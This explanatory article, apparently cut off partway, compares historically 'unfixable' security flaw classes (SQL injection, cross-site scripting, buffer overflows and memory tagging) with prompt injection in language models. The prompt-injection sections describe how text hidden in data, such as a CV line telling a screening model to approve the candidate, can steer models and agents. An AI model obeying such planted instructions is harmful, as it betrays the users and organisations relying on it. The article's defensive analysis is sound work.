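# Security flaws called architecturally unfixable: what became of them, and what that implies for prompt injection

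## What does it mean to call a security flaw unfixable?

A security flaw is a defect in software or hardware that lets an attacker do something the system's owner meant to prevent, such as reading private files or running a program on someone else's machine. Vendors fix most flaws with a patch, a small change to the code that users install. Some flaws are hard to fix this way because they come from the system's design rather than a mistake in a line of code. Engineers call these flaws architectural, and sometimes unpatchable or unfixable. In the last few years, they have begun to use the same words for flaws in large language models, the text-predicting programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

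"Unfixable" can describe very different situations. A flaw in the permanent memory of a phone chip is unfixable, but the problem ends once the last affected phone is discarded. A flaw that is mathematically impossible to repair would also be unfixable, and replacing devices would not end it.

### One flaw or a whole class

The security industry catalogues flaws at two levels. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier refers to one publicly known flaw in one product. A CWE entry describes a type of flaw that may occur in thousands of products, according to *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)*, a glossary entry from the open-source security foundation OpenSSF. The *CWE Glossary* from MITRE, the American non-profit that runs the list, uses "weakness" for the underlying condition and "vulnerability" for the exploitable flaw that results from it. A vulnerability class is a family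 of flaws with the same underlying cause, so it belongs at the CWE level. People who call software unfixable usually mean that it has a class of flaws they see no way to eliminate.

Whether a class of flaws looks fixable depends largely on how broadly the class is defined. MITRE's entries range from the very abstract, such as "Incorrect Calculation", to the misuse of a single operator in the C programming language. Nobody will ever eliminate incorrect calculation, but a strict enough compiler could plausibly rule out the misused operator. A comparison between two classes is therefore fair only if they are about equally broad.

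Patching flaws one at a time does little to eliminate a class of flaws. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) collected estimates of 0.5 defects per thousand lines of code in 1986, 0.76 in 2014 and 1 in 2019. The NCSC's *A method to assess 'forgivable' vs 'unforgivable' vulnerabilities* treats the rate as roughly constant. That is generous, since the last figure is double the first, but the estimates come from different sources and may not be comparable. The paper also cites a finding that the amount of source code in a system doubles on average every three and a half years, so even a constant defect rate would keep producing new flaws. Addressing whole classes of flaws looks more promising. The NCSC took MITRE's 25 most dangerous weaknesses of 2023, a list based on 43,996 recorded flaws, and identified eleven types of countermeasure that together address all 25.

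### When data passes for instructions

Several of the best-known classes of security flaw arise because data is mistaken for instructions, which can also happen without a computer. Suppose a homeowner leaves notes for a house sitter on the kitchen table, and the sitter puts the day's post on the same table and works through the pile. A stranger has sent a card asking for the back door to stay unlocked on Tuesday. If only the wording distinguishes the owner's notes from the post, the sitter may well leave the door unlocked. The sitter would then be treating the card as an instruction, when it was data to put aside for the owner.

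Computer systems can mistake data for commands wherever one channel carries both. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces this confusion through buffer overflows (input spills into memory that controls the program), SQL injection (text from a web form becomes part of a database command), cross-site scripting (a visitor's text becomes part of a page's code) and prompt injection. The general remedy is instruction-data separation, in which the system itself enforces a boundary that stops it from executing supplied data as commands. The homeowner could get the same effect by giving orders only over the telephone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this separation a cornerstone of security in modern operating systems.

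A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents the task involves as a single run of text, called a prompt. Prompt injection is an attack in which the model follows, as an instruction, text it was given to process. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022, by analogy with SQL injection. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* gives a harmless example. A recruiter's software tells a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements of a job, then pastes in each candidate's CV. One candidate has hidden a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for an interview. If the model approves the CV for that reason, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction.

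The applicant in this story never touches the recruiter's software, which makes the attack an indirect prompt injection. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes direct from indirect injection by who the user is. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and types the manipulative text into the application. In an indirect injection, the user is the victim, and the attacker has planted the text in a web page, email or file that the application will read later. Indirect injection also scales better, since a single page containing the text can reach every user whose application retrieves it. The potential harm is greater when the model works as an agent, meaning that it can use tools to send mail, move money or change files, because the attacker's text can then cause actions where a chatbot would only produce a reply.

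A popular definition of instruction-data separation, according to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), is that the model should follow no instruction in text tagged as "data". Developers can already add tags, delimiters and warnings to a prompt, but these are only more text for the model to read. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates them as useful engineering practice that creates no hard boundary. Even perfect separation would not solve the whole problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that false data can still corrupt an agent's actions, for instance by supplying the details it passes to a tool, even when the agent has obeyed no outside instruction.

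### Complete fixes, mitigations and containment

A complete fix makes a class of flaw impossible wherever developers apply it. The standard example is the parameterised query, which prevents SQL injection in any database call that uses it properly. The developer writes the command in advance with marked gaps for the user's input, and the database never treats what fills those gaps as part of the command. CISA's *Eliminating SQL Injection Vulnerabilities in Software* (2024), an alert that the US cybersecurity agency issued with the FBI, says that this separation eliminates the risk. The protection works for any input because it doesn't depend on detecting suspicious input.

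A mitigation makes attacks rarer or harder but leaves their cause in place. The house sitter might learn to distrust unfamiliar handwriting, which would stop careless forgers. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends filters that look for injected instructions, but claims only that strong controls on input "can partially mitigate" many common risks. Partial protection is still worth having. Narisetty and colleagues say that defences that rely on the model offer no guarantee against a determined attacker, which is a weaker claim than that they always fail.

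Containment means accepting that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can reach, much as a homeowner might not give a sitter the key to the safe. The same joint guidance calls for mechanisms that limit the "blast radius" when an agent misbehaves, and for organisations to use agents only on low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Containment doesn't protect anything inside the limit. The NCSC makes this point about the sandbox, a sealed environment for running a program. A sandbox limits the damage an attacker can do to the operating system, but the attacker may still compromise the rest of the application. Residual risk is the risk that remains once all the chosen defences are in place.

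Security documents often call all of these "mitigations", including parameterised queries. A reader who learns that a class of flaws "has mitigations" therefore cannot tell whether they prevent those flaws entirely or only make them harder to exploit.

### Four claims in one word

"Unfixable" can make at least four separate claims, and evidence that refutes one of them may have no bearing on the rest.

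**Nobody can patch the units already sold.** This claim means that engineers can't get a fix into existing devices, even if they know exactly what the correct code would be. For example, the first code that an iPhone's processor runs sits in read-only memory, so when researchers found a flaw in it, CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, noted that no firmware update could reach it. Paganini (2026), in *usbliter8 Brings Unpatchable BootROM Exploit to Apple A12 and A13 Devices*, describes another such case from June 2026. Only an update that runs on the affected units and closes the hole would refute the claim. The claim still holds for the Nintendo Switch games console, because its makers could repair its boot flaw only in newly manufactured units, according to MITRE's *Unpatchable Hardware Root of Trust*.

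Calling a flaw unfixable can mean that **no fix exists within the present design**. Only a fix that keeps that design would refute this claim. A redesign that removes the flaw would, if anything, support it.

Mathematical results about prompt injection tend to be of this kind even when they sound more sweeping. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, prove that perfect prevention is impossible for models with three features. The model converts trusted and untrusted text into numbers in the same way and processes them together; it has no unforgeable mark of where each piece came from; and the outcome of that shared process decides matters such as whether to use a tool. Part of the proof asks how well an ideal observer could tell, from one of the model's internal states, whether trusted or untrusted text produced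 it. If both are equally likely beforehand, the lowest achievable error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far two probability distributions differ, from 0 when they are identical to 1 when they do not overlap at all. Any overlap means some errors. At the input the overlap is certain, because the word "the" becomes the same string of numbers whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, where context has altered those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and do not derive it, so a model that kept the two kinds of text wholly apart internally would escape this part of the argument.

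Pant and colleagues also state that their result does not apply to models that process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, models whose wiring prevents untrusted text from influencing control decisions, or systems in which separate software controls what the model may do. The result rules out a guarantee that merely changing the encoding of untrusted text will never alter a control decision. It does not establish how often such a change would alter one, which could be once in ten attempts or once in a billion.

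**A fix exists but costs too much.** This claim is about money and effort, so a change in prices can settle it without any technical discovery. The NCSC scored each of its eleven countermeasures from 1 to 3 on cost, on how widely developers understand it, and on technical feasibility, then added the scores to get a total between 3 (easiest) and 9 (hardest). Checking input before using it scored 3, and switching to a safer programming language scored 8. Those scores assume that developers adopt the measure at the start of a project, and the NCSC warns that cost and difficulty rise dramatically when it is retrofitted. The same fix can therefore be affordable for a new product but too expensive for an old one, so the claim can be checked only if it specifies the product and the date. It also has to specify who pays, because the vendor pays for the repair while its customers bear much of the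 damage from a breach.

**No complete fix is possible even in principle.** This is by far the strongest claim. It means that no system that does the same job could be free of the flaw, whatever its design or price. Establishing this takes a proof that covers every possible design. A long run of broken defences is not enough, because the next design might work. A single complete fix would refute the claim, if the repaired system still did the job.

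A complete fix is hard to recognise, however. Herley (2016) argues in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that observation can show that a system is insecure, but can't show that an arbitrary system is secure. A defence that has survived a thousand attacks may fall to the next one. The case for a complete fix therefore has to rest on how the defence works. With parameterised queries, for example, one can explain why the input never becomes part of the command. In IEEE's *Cormac Herley Rethinks How We Measure Cybercrime's Impact and Cybersecurity's Effectiveness*, Herley remarks that a person who calls something insecure can never be proved wrong. A claim that a flaw is unfixable is similarly hard to disprove if it names no design, price or set of devices.

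It is not yet known whether prompt injection is unfixable in principle. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists as an open research problem whether anyone can build a practical language model that provably keeps instructions and data apart.

### What can become of a flaw

Past cases need a scale with more than two points on it. Four outcomes cover most of them.

| Outcome | What happened to the cause | Who is still exposed |
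|---|---|---|
| Removed wherever the fix is applied | A complete fix ends the class in every system that adopts it | Systems whose makers have not adopted it |
| Contained | The cause remains, but other controls limit what a successful attack can do | Whatever lies inside the limits |
| Outlived through replacement | Nobody repaired the affected systems; successors without the flaw took their place | Old units still in use |
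| Still open | The cause remains, and no dependable limit surrounds it | Everyone who uses the system |

Calling a flaw "fixed" can mean that a fix exists or that the fix is widely used, and a flaw with an easy remedy can still be common. When CISA (2024) announced its SQL injection alert, it complained that manufacturers were still shipping products with the defect, even though the problem and effective remedies had been common knowledge for two decades. SQL injection could therefore be called either fixed or unfixed. The NCSC found a similar pattern across a wider range of flaws. Most of the 13 vulnerabilities that a 2007 MITRE paper called unforgivable, because they were easy to find and kept recurring, still exist in one form or another.

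A yes-or-no answer also ignores that a class of flaw may be fixable in some systems and not in others. For example, a flaw can be fixed in consoles from a late production run but remain unfixable in those from an early run. The answer also doesn't distinguish a flaw that can ruin a company from one that can disrupt only a single isolated process, a difference that matters to the people who run those systems.

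Official bodies, security specialists and AI companies now make such claims about prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the NCSC, thinks it may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be. Ariel Fogel of the software-security group OWASP calls it an "unresolved problem" within the architecture of generative AI, as Poireault reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026). OpenAI writes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

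## Were SQL injection and cross-site scripting fixed?

SQL injection has a well-known and complete fix, and the remedies for cross-site scripting are nearly as well known. Yet MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranked cross-site scripting first and SQL injection second.

### How a surname becomes part of a command

Suppose a company's staff look up customers' phone numbers by typing a surname into a web page. For a customer called Smith, the program behind the page sends the database this command, or query, written in SQL, the language that most databases use:

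```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = 'Smith'
```

The programmer wrote everything except "Smith". The program builds the query by joining the text up to and including the opening quotation mark, whatever the user typed, and the closing quotation mark. The database receives only the finished line, with nothing to mark which characters the user typed. It uses the quotation marks to find where the surname begins and ends.

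Now someone looks up O'Brien. The database takes the apostrophe for the closing quotation mark, reads the surname as "O", and parses "Brien" as the next part of the command. That isn't valid SQL, so the query fails. This is only a bug, but an attacker could type an apostrophe followed by valid SQL, and the database would run the attacker's command with the web page's permissions. David C notes that an attacker may be able to copy or alter the entire database this way, or even run programs on the machine that hosts it.

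With a parameterised query, the program sends the command with a gap in it:

```
SELECT phone FROM customers WHERE surname = ?
```

The database first parses this line as a command to compare one column with one value and return a phone number. The program supplies the value separately, after the database has finished interpreting the command, so the database never interprets the value as SQL. It treats O'Brien as seven characters to compare with the stored surnames. It compares an attacker's text the same way and finds no match.

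Parameterising a query protects only that query. If developers parameterise all but one of a program's four hundred queries, an attacker can still exploit the one they missed. Text that entered the database safely can also cause an injection later, if another part of the program retrieves it and joins it into a new query.

A parameter can hold only a value, such as a surname or a price. It can't hold a table name, a column name or the sort direction of the results, because the database needs those to determine what the command does. *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) described a file supplied with Microsoft's web server that let a visitor choose the name of a table for the database to create. A parameter would not have helped there. Developers who let users make such choices have to check them against a fixed list of permitted options.

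A parameterised query also doesn't check whether the user is allowed to see the data it returns. If a customer can type in a neighbour's account number and see the neighbour's bills, the query has worked as written. This kind of failure, called broken access control, ranks first in OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025).

### A remedy from the start

The article by rain.forest.puppy, published on Christmas Day 1998 in the online hacker magazine *Phrack*, is one of the earliest public descriptions of SQL injection. It covers many weaknesses in web software for Windows. Near the end, it describes attackers "piggybacking" their own commands onto a developer's query, though it does not use the term "SQL injection".

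A colleague of rain.forest.puppy had already reported the matter to Microsoft, whose database the article examines. According to the article, the company answered that this was not a problem and nobody needed to do anything to stop it. We have only the hackers' account of that exchange. Microsoft did have a point, because its database was designed to accept several commands in a row. The mistake was in the web programs that passed visitors' text to it.

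Some of Microsoft's web tools already had a partial defence, called escaping. IDC files, which connected web pages to databases, doubled every apostrophe a visitor typed so that SQL would treat it as part of the text. This handled names like O'Brien correctly. But SQL puts no quotation marks around numbers, so escaping did nothing to stop an attacker who typed SQL into a phone number field, where there was no quotation mark to get past. Microsoft's newer ASP pages did no escaping unless the developer added it.

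The article's database section ends by advising developers to escape apostrophes, check that numbers contain only digits and block access to the database's most powerful functions. "Best of all", they should stop putting raw SQL in web applications and pass the visitor's input as parameters to procedures stored in the database. The preferred remedy was therefore published on the same day as the attack.

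Many developers relied on escaping anyway, or on blocklists, which reject input containing suspicious words or characters. Both require developers to anticipate what an attacker might type and to handle input correctly everywhere it enters a query. In a 2024 alert on SQL injection, CISA and the FBI call such cleaning of input "brittle", hard to enforce at scale and often possible to bypass. Developers using the popular MySQL database had less choice before 2004, when, according to the alert, it gained prepared statements, the feature behind parameterised queries.

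People did not always use the feature when they had it. About ten years after the *Phrack* article, the Pwnie Awards, annual prizes for notable security research and failures, noted a surge in automated SQL injection attacks that had reportedly compromised more than half a million websites. In 2013 OWASP still ranked injection flaws as the top risk to web applications, according to eWEEK's *OWASP Lists Top 10 Most Critical Web Application Risks* (2013).

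Safer defaults probably did more to reduce these flaws than better advice did. Many developers now rarely write SQL themselves and instead use an object-relational mapper, a library that turns ordinary program code into database queries and normally parameterises them. heise's *Awareness for Web Security* credits these libraries, along with wider knowledge of prepared statements, for the decline of SQL injection, but notes that they make the flaw much harder to introduce, not impossible. Most such libraries still let a developer write raw SQL for an awkward query. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written by penetration testers, who break into clients' systems to find their flaws, goes further and says that with modern frameworks a developer almost has to make an extra effort to create a SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw.

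Products that kept an unsafe query could still do great damage. In 2023 the criminal group Cl0p exploited SQL injection in MOVEit, a Progress Software program that organisations use to send each other large files. Progress issued patches for three critical vulnerabilities between 31 May and 15 June. Security Boulevard's *CISA, FBI Push Software Developers to Eliminate SQL Injection Flaws* (2024) cites the security firm Emsisoft's count of 2,769 affected organisations and almost 95 million affected people. The organisations that ran MOVEit could not parameterise its queries themselves, because the code belonged to Progress. They could only install the patches once these existed, or take the program offline.

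No security authority seems to have called SQL injection unfixable. An obscure claim of that kind may exist, but it would have been wrong from the start because the *Phrack* article included a remedy. In *Web Application Disassembly with ODBC Error Messages*, a 2001 conference paper, Litchfield instead blamed developers' "lack of understanding, or even a complete ignorance" of the problem. In *Secure by Design Alert*, a 2024 news item from the security training institute SANS, an editor calls SQL injection the "least necessary" vulnerability because it is so easy to prevent and find.

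The closest thing to an unfixable flaw in the early record is the IDC file. Its design gave developers no way to apply the recommended defences, so rain.forest.puppy told them to switch to ASP pages. The flaw was limited to that one file format, and replacing the format dealt with it. SQL injection as a whole is a case of slow adoption of known defences. Nobody is known to have predicted that it could never be fixed, so it can't serve as an example of engineers proving such a prediction wrong.

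### Rare on websites, common in the records

David C writes that SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010 and that the flaw is "now rarely seen in websites". The post gives no figures, and several standard statistics seem to contradict it.

MITRE ranks weaknesses by how many CVE records each accounts for and how severe those flaws are on average. SQL injection rose from third place in 2024 to second in 2025. *XSS Ranked #1 Top Threat of 2025 by MITRE and CISA*, by the security writer Helme, reports 3,758 SQL injection records in MITRE's raw data, nearly a tenth of the 39,080 total. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025) puts the increase over the previous year at almost 1,000. The vulnerability database GCVE listed 29,138 records tagged as SQL injection in August 2026, so one year's records would make up roughly an eighth of all records ever tagged that way. Older records often lack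 such tags, which exaggerates the share, but the number of reports has clearly not been falling since 2010.

Part of the recent rise comes from record-keeping. More flaws of every kind received CVE identifiers, and more of the records included the underlying weakness. The organisation issuing the identifier also supplied the type of weakness for 67% of records, up from 53% a year earlier. MITRE mentions these changes as possible causes of shifts in the ranking but doesn't estimate how much of the increase they explain.

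A more basic difficulty is that a CVE normally describes a flaw in a product that other people install, not in a single website. If a bank finds SQL injection in a website that its own staff built, it usually repairs the site and no CVE record appears. But a flaw in a plug-in with forty users gets a CVE that counts as much as MOVEit's. One GCVE record concerns a gym management system from a small software project, and such records provide little evidence about the websites that most people visit.

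The organisations that assign CVE identifiers have changed too. Large software vendors used to dominate, but The Stack, a technology news site, reports a "WordPress Effect" in 2025, in which two firms specialising in the security of WordPress plug-ins became leading sources of new records. WordPress is a popular system for building websites, and thousands of different developers write its plug-ins, or add-ons. Close inspection of so much code of uneven quality produces many records, even if professionally built sites are improving.

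OWASP's figures are closer to what David C describes, because they measure how many tested applications contain a flaw. The data covers more than 2.8 million applications, and each application counts once for a given weakness, however many instances it has. OWASP calls SQL injection "low frequency/high impact". Security companies supplied much of the data, so it probably over-represents applications whose owners care enough to have them tested.

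OWASP's rankings are weaker evidence than that description. Injection fell from third in 2021 to fifth in 2025, but only because misconfiguration and supply-chain failures overtook it. The change since 2013 is slightly stronger evidence. That year, injection ranked first and cross-site scripting ranked third as a separate category, while the 2025 injection category includes both and ranks fifth. But a rank also depends on the other categories in the list, so the rankings can't show how far the number of vulnerable sites has fallen.

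Only four of the 3,758 SQL injection records were in CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. SQL injection is also missing from the ten weaknesses in MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights*, which ranks weaknesses by known exploitation. MITRE suggests several general reasons why a weakness might rank high among reports but low among attacks, including that scanning tools find it easily. Many of the products with recorded SQL injection flaws are probably also too obscure to interest criminals. However, the catalogue leaves out flaws without a CVE and exploitation that nobody noticed.

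| Measure, 2025 | SQL injection | Cross-site scripting | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE records in the dataset | 3,758 | 7,303 | Helme |
| Rank among dangerous weaknesses | 2nd | 1st | MITRE |
| Records with known exploitation | 4 | 7 | MITRE |
| Rank among exploited weaknesses | Outside the top ten | 10th | MITRE |
| Pattern in tested applications | Low frequency, high impact | High frequency, low impact | OWASP |

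CISA sees exploitation as a more serious problem. In August 2026 it published a review of fiscal years 2024 and 2025 that, according to the security company Oligo Security, names SQL injection among six core drivers of real compromises. The review covers a longer period than MITRE's list of exploited weaknesses, which may explain some of the disagreement. SQL injection can also matter a great deal even when it makes up a small share of known attacks, as the flaw in a single product, MOVEit, showed.

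David C's statement is therefore believable for websites that professionals build with current frameworks and still maintain. Nobody has shown that it holds for the many small sites running old plug-ins, and it would be false of software in general. The CISA and FBI alert that calls SQL injection "still a prevalent class" is about commercial software products, so it doesn't contradict a claim about websites.

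CISA attributes the persistence of such flaws to the culture of software companies, according to Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (2026). The article reports that 41.5% of the entries in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws belong to types that have appeared in MITRE's Top 25 nearly every year since 2019. It also criticizes the review for not explaining why years of voluntary pledges by vendors have achieved so little. In a message on The Mail Archive, a contributor to a CWE mailing list asked when releasing software with these familiar weaknesses becomes negligence. That seems a fair question for SQL injection, because the fix takes little work in new code and only the vendor can apply it.

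### Cross-site scripting

A web page reaches the browser as one text. Angle brackets and other symbols separate the words a reader sees from the formatting and from scripts, small programs the browser runs. If a shop prints customers' reviews on its product pages unchanged, a reviewer could include a script, and the browser of anyone who opened the page would run it as though the shop had written it. The script could then do much of what that visitor could do on the site, such as changing an address or placing an order.

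The basic remedy is output encoding. Before the shop's software inserts a review into the page, it replaces each special character with a code that the browser displays as that character but does not act on. For example, a left angle bracket becomes `&lt;`. For ordinary text in the body of a page, this works as reliably as a parameterised query.

However, the right encoding depends on where in the web page the text goes. An encoding that is safe in a paragraph may not protect a link or a script, just as doubling apostrophes did not protect a field for numbers. Developers who encode by hand have to choose correctly every time. Automatic escaping relieves them of most of this work, because the template system that assembles the page encodes every inserted value unless the developer explicitly asks for raw text.

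Some sites need raw text, for example to let users write posts with bold type and links. They have to filter the markup and let only harmless parts through, which is harder than encoding everything. Modern pages also build much of their content in the browser, after the server's templates have finished, so escaping on the server leaves some of the risk.

Trusted Types, a browser feature, deals with part of this second problem. When a site enables it, the browser functions that can turn text into running code no longer accept ordinary text, only values that have passed through code designated by the site's developers. Security reviewers can then concentrate on a few functions instead of reading the whole program. Google built a similar rule into its development tools, which reject code that uses the dangerous functions directly. Its engineers reported in 2021 that cross-site scripting flaws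 in the company's code had become less frequent over two years of using the rule.

Content Security Policy takes effect after an attacker inserts something into a page. The site sends the browser a policy specifying the approved scripts, and the browser refuses to run any others. The flaw remains, and the protection depends on the policy. A site that approves any script written directly into its pages loses most of the protection.

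Narisetty and colleagues describe SQL injection as solved and cross-site scripting as contained by output encoding and Content Security Policy. "Contained" is accurate for the policy but slightly understates encoding, which removes the cause wherever developers apply the right form of it. Unlike SQL injection, cross-site scripting has no single, simple construction that prevents it in nearly every case, so prevention depends more on the tools developers use. WordPress, for example, largely leaves plug-in developers to call the encoding functions themselves. In Patchstack's *2025 mid-year WordPress vulnerability report* (2025), cross-site scripting makes up 34.7% of the vulnerabilities found in the first half of that year, more than any other type.

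## Were buffer overflows fixed?

Buffer overflows had a complete fix before SQL injection existed. Programming languages that check every memory access prevent them, and such languages are older than C, the language behind most overflows. But using one meant giving up C, and for decades few people who wrote operating systems or browsers would do that. Most kept the flaw and added mitigations. Since about 2019, Google's work on Android has shown that a large system can remove most of these flaws without rewriting its old code.

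### How an overflow takes over a program

A buffer is a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data, such as sixteen characters for a user's name. If the program copies in a forty-character name without checking the length, the last twenty-four characters overwrite whatever comes after the buffer. Often that is other data, and the program crashes or gives a wrong answer.

An overflow sometimes overwrites a record of what the program should do next. When a program starts a subtask, it saves the address of the instruction it will return to afterwards. This return address is kept on the stack, the same area of memory that holds the subtask's buffers. An overflow can replace it with an address the attacker has chosen, and the processor will jump there when the subtask ends. As with SQL injection, the attacker's data ends up where the system reads its commands.

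The attacker doesn't always need to redirect the program. *SoK: Eternal War in Memory* (Szekeres, Payer and colleagues, 2013), a survey of attacks and defences, gives the example of a program that stores whether the current user is an administrator. An overflow that changes "false" to "true" gives the attacker an administrator's powers, while the program still runs the steps its developer wrote.

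C permits this because it refers to a buffer by its address, or pointer, and an ordinary pointer doesn't record the buffer's length. A program can check that a copy will fit only if the programmer keeps track of the length separately. Under the C standard, writing past the end of a buffer is undefined behaviour, so a compiler need not add a check. This design keeps C fast and gives programmers the direct control of the machine that operating systems need.

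A related mistake, use after free, occurs when a program gives back memory but later uses its old pointer to it. The program may then read or change something else that now occupies the space. A program has memory safety if it touches only memory belonging to the object it is working on, and only while that object exists. Most published figures count memory-safety flaws, a broader class than buffer overflows.

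### From a 1972 report to a company memo

Google Security Engineering's *Secure by Design* (2024) traces the first report of memory-safety flaws to Anderson and colleagues in 1972. In November 1988 the Morris worm, a self-copying program written by a graduate student, spread across the early internet partly by overflowing a buffer in a common Unix service. The usual estimate, a rough guess, is that it infected 6,000 computers, about a tenth of those online.

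Much faster worms followed once businesses had connected their computers. Code Red exploited a buffer overflow in Microsoft's web server in July 2001, Slammer exploited one in its database software in January 2003, and Blaster exploited one in Windows itself that August. After Code Red, in January 2002, Bill Gates sent Microsoft's staff the Trustworthy Computing memo, which told them to choose security over new features whenever the two conflicted.

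Slammer and Blaster both exploited flaws that Microsoft had already patched, on machines whose owners hadn't installed the patch. This was a good argument for defences that work even when a particular flaw is still there.

### Defences for programs that stay in C

The direct remedy is a bounds check, which compares the length of the input with the size of the buffer before copying. A correct check removes one flaw with almost no overhead, just as a parameterised query protects one database call. But a large C program needs many such checks, and Szekeres and colleagues considered it infeasible to find and fix every mistake by hand.

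Software can add the checks automatically. SoftBound, a research tool, records the first and last valid address for every pointer and tests each use against them. Its developers proved that it catches every out-of-bounds access, as long as the whole program, including its libraries, has been processed with the tool. A companion tool, CETS, catches use-after-free errors. Together they are a complete fix for existing C code, but on average they more than double a program's running time.

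**Stack canaries** came next, with the tool StackGuard in 1998. The program places a secret random value, the canary, between its buffers and the return address, and checks it before using the address. An overflow that runs into the return address also changes the canary, so the program stops. The check slows the program by less than 1%. It misses writes that jump over the canary and doesn't protect other nearby data. An attacker who has learned the secret value can include it in the overflow and pass the check.

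**Non-executable memory** defends against attackers who send machine code as input and then make the program run it. The operating system marks each area of memory as writable or executable but never both, and the processor enforces the marking. Pant and colleagues date hardware support to AMD's 2003 chips and widespread operating system support to 2004. The overhead is close to zero, but browsers need exceptions because they generate code as they run.

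This separated instructions from data in hardware, and it stopped processors from executing data that an attacker supplied. Attackers responded by reusing fragments of code already in the program. Their data could still determine which of the program's own instructions ran, and in what order.

**Address randomisation** makes such reuse harder. The system loads code and data at different addresses each time, so the attacker doesn't know where to send the program. A second flaw that reveals an address can undo the protection. Randomising libraries had almost no effect on speed. Randomising the main program as well slowed 32-bit machines by about 10%, so in 2013 most Linux distributions left it at a fixed address.

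**Control-flow integrity** limits where a program can jump. The compiler works out the legitimate destinations in advance, and the program checks each jump against them. An attacker may still be able to choose a wrong destination from the permitted set. The check also does not protect the administrator setting in the earlier example, because changing it involves no improper jump. The original version slowed programs by about 16%. Since 2018, Apple's phone chips have included a related protection that signs pointers so that the processor can detect forged ones.

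The figures that Szekeres and colleagues collected show how closely adoption followed cost.

| Defence | Average slowdown | Highest slowdown | In wide use in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-executable memory | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Address randomisation, libraries only | 0% | 0% | Yes |
| Stack canaries | 0% | 5% | Yes |
| Address randomisation, whole program, 32-bit | 10% | 26% | No |
| Control-flow integrity, original version | 16% | 45% | No |
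| Automatic bounds checks (SoftBound) | 67% | 150% | No |
| Full memory safety (SoftBound with CETS) | 116% | 300% | No |

These numbers are rough, since each tool's developers tested it themselves on their own machines. Even so, the only complete fix in the table causes a slowdown more than ten times the limit of roughly 10% that Szekeres and colleagues give for wide adoption.

The survey reported that attackers could defeat every protection then in use. It called rewriting vulnerable programs in safer languages "unrealistic", because billions of lines of code already existed in C and its close relative C++, and because operating systems need low-level control. It also dismissed new hardware features as unrealistic and considered only changes to software. In the terms of the first section, this was a claim that the fix would take too much work and money, and in 2013 that was correct. Safer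 languages and hardware features have both made progress since then.

### Checks built into the processor

Arm, whose designs most phone chips use, published its Memory Tagging Extension (MTE) in 2019. MTE gives each block of allocated memory a small tag and puts the same tag in the pointer to that block. The processor compares the two whenever the program uses the pointer. If a write runs over into a neighbouring block with a different tag, the program crashes instead of corrupting that block. The system also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, which catches many use-after-free errors. But a tag has only sixteen possible values, so an attacker's blind guess will sometimes be right.

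Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* lists further weaknesses. In one of MTE's modes, the processor reports a mismatch only after a delay, during which an attacker can act. The original design also left some memory untagged and unchecked. On Google's Pixel phones, researchers recovered the tags from side effects of the processor's guesses about what to do next, a kind of flaw that the next section covers.

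Apple worked with Arm on a stricter version of memory tagging and spent about five years building a system around it, called Memory Integrity Enforcement, which it introduced in 2025 with the iPhone 17. The system always checks tags immediately, keeps them secret, and sorts blocks of memory by type so that one kind of data rarely replaces another. It covers the kernel, the core of the operating system, and more than 70 other system processes. Apple's own security researchers tested it by trying to adapt exploit chains from real spyware, and they could not rebuild any of them.

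An overflow that stays inside one block of memory can still succeed, since the whole block has the same tag. Apple calls such cases extremely rare. It says its goal is to make spyware far more expensive, which is the goal of a mitigation, and it devoted chip area, processor speed and memory to this. Older iPhones don't have the tag checks.

In May 2026 the security company Calif reported getting past the protection on a Mac with Apple's M5 chip. According to the company's account, quoted in *Memory Integrity Enforcement Exploit*, the attack combined two flaws to give full control of the machine to someone who already had an ordinary account on it. Calif called it the first public attack of its kind on that chip. The attack shows that the protection is not a complete fix, but it doesn't show that the protection failed, because Apple had not promised that such attacks were impossible.

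**CHERI**, a design from the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, goes further by replacing ordinary pointers with "capabilities", which hold both an address and the range of memory the pointer may reach. The processor rejects any access outside that range. It also keeps a hidden marker on each valid capability, so a program cannot forge one from ordinary data. The protection doesn't rely on a secret that an attacker could guess or steal. Preventing use after free requires additional software, and an overflow from one part of an object into another can still get through unless the compiler sets narrower limits.

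CHERI would come close to a complete fix for buffer overflows in existing C programs. But it needs new processors, larger pointers, recompiled software and changes to some programs. Arm gave researchers a prototype called Morello in 2022, but CHERI has hardly reached ordinary computers since.

### Safe languages, starting with new code

In a memory-safe language, the programmer doesn't have to remember the checks. Java, for instance, checks every array index against the array's length and releases memory only when nothing refers to it. Automatic clean-up slows the program and gives the programmer less control, which makes Java a poor choice for a kernel.

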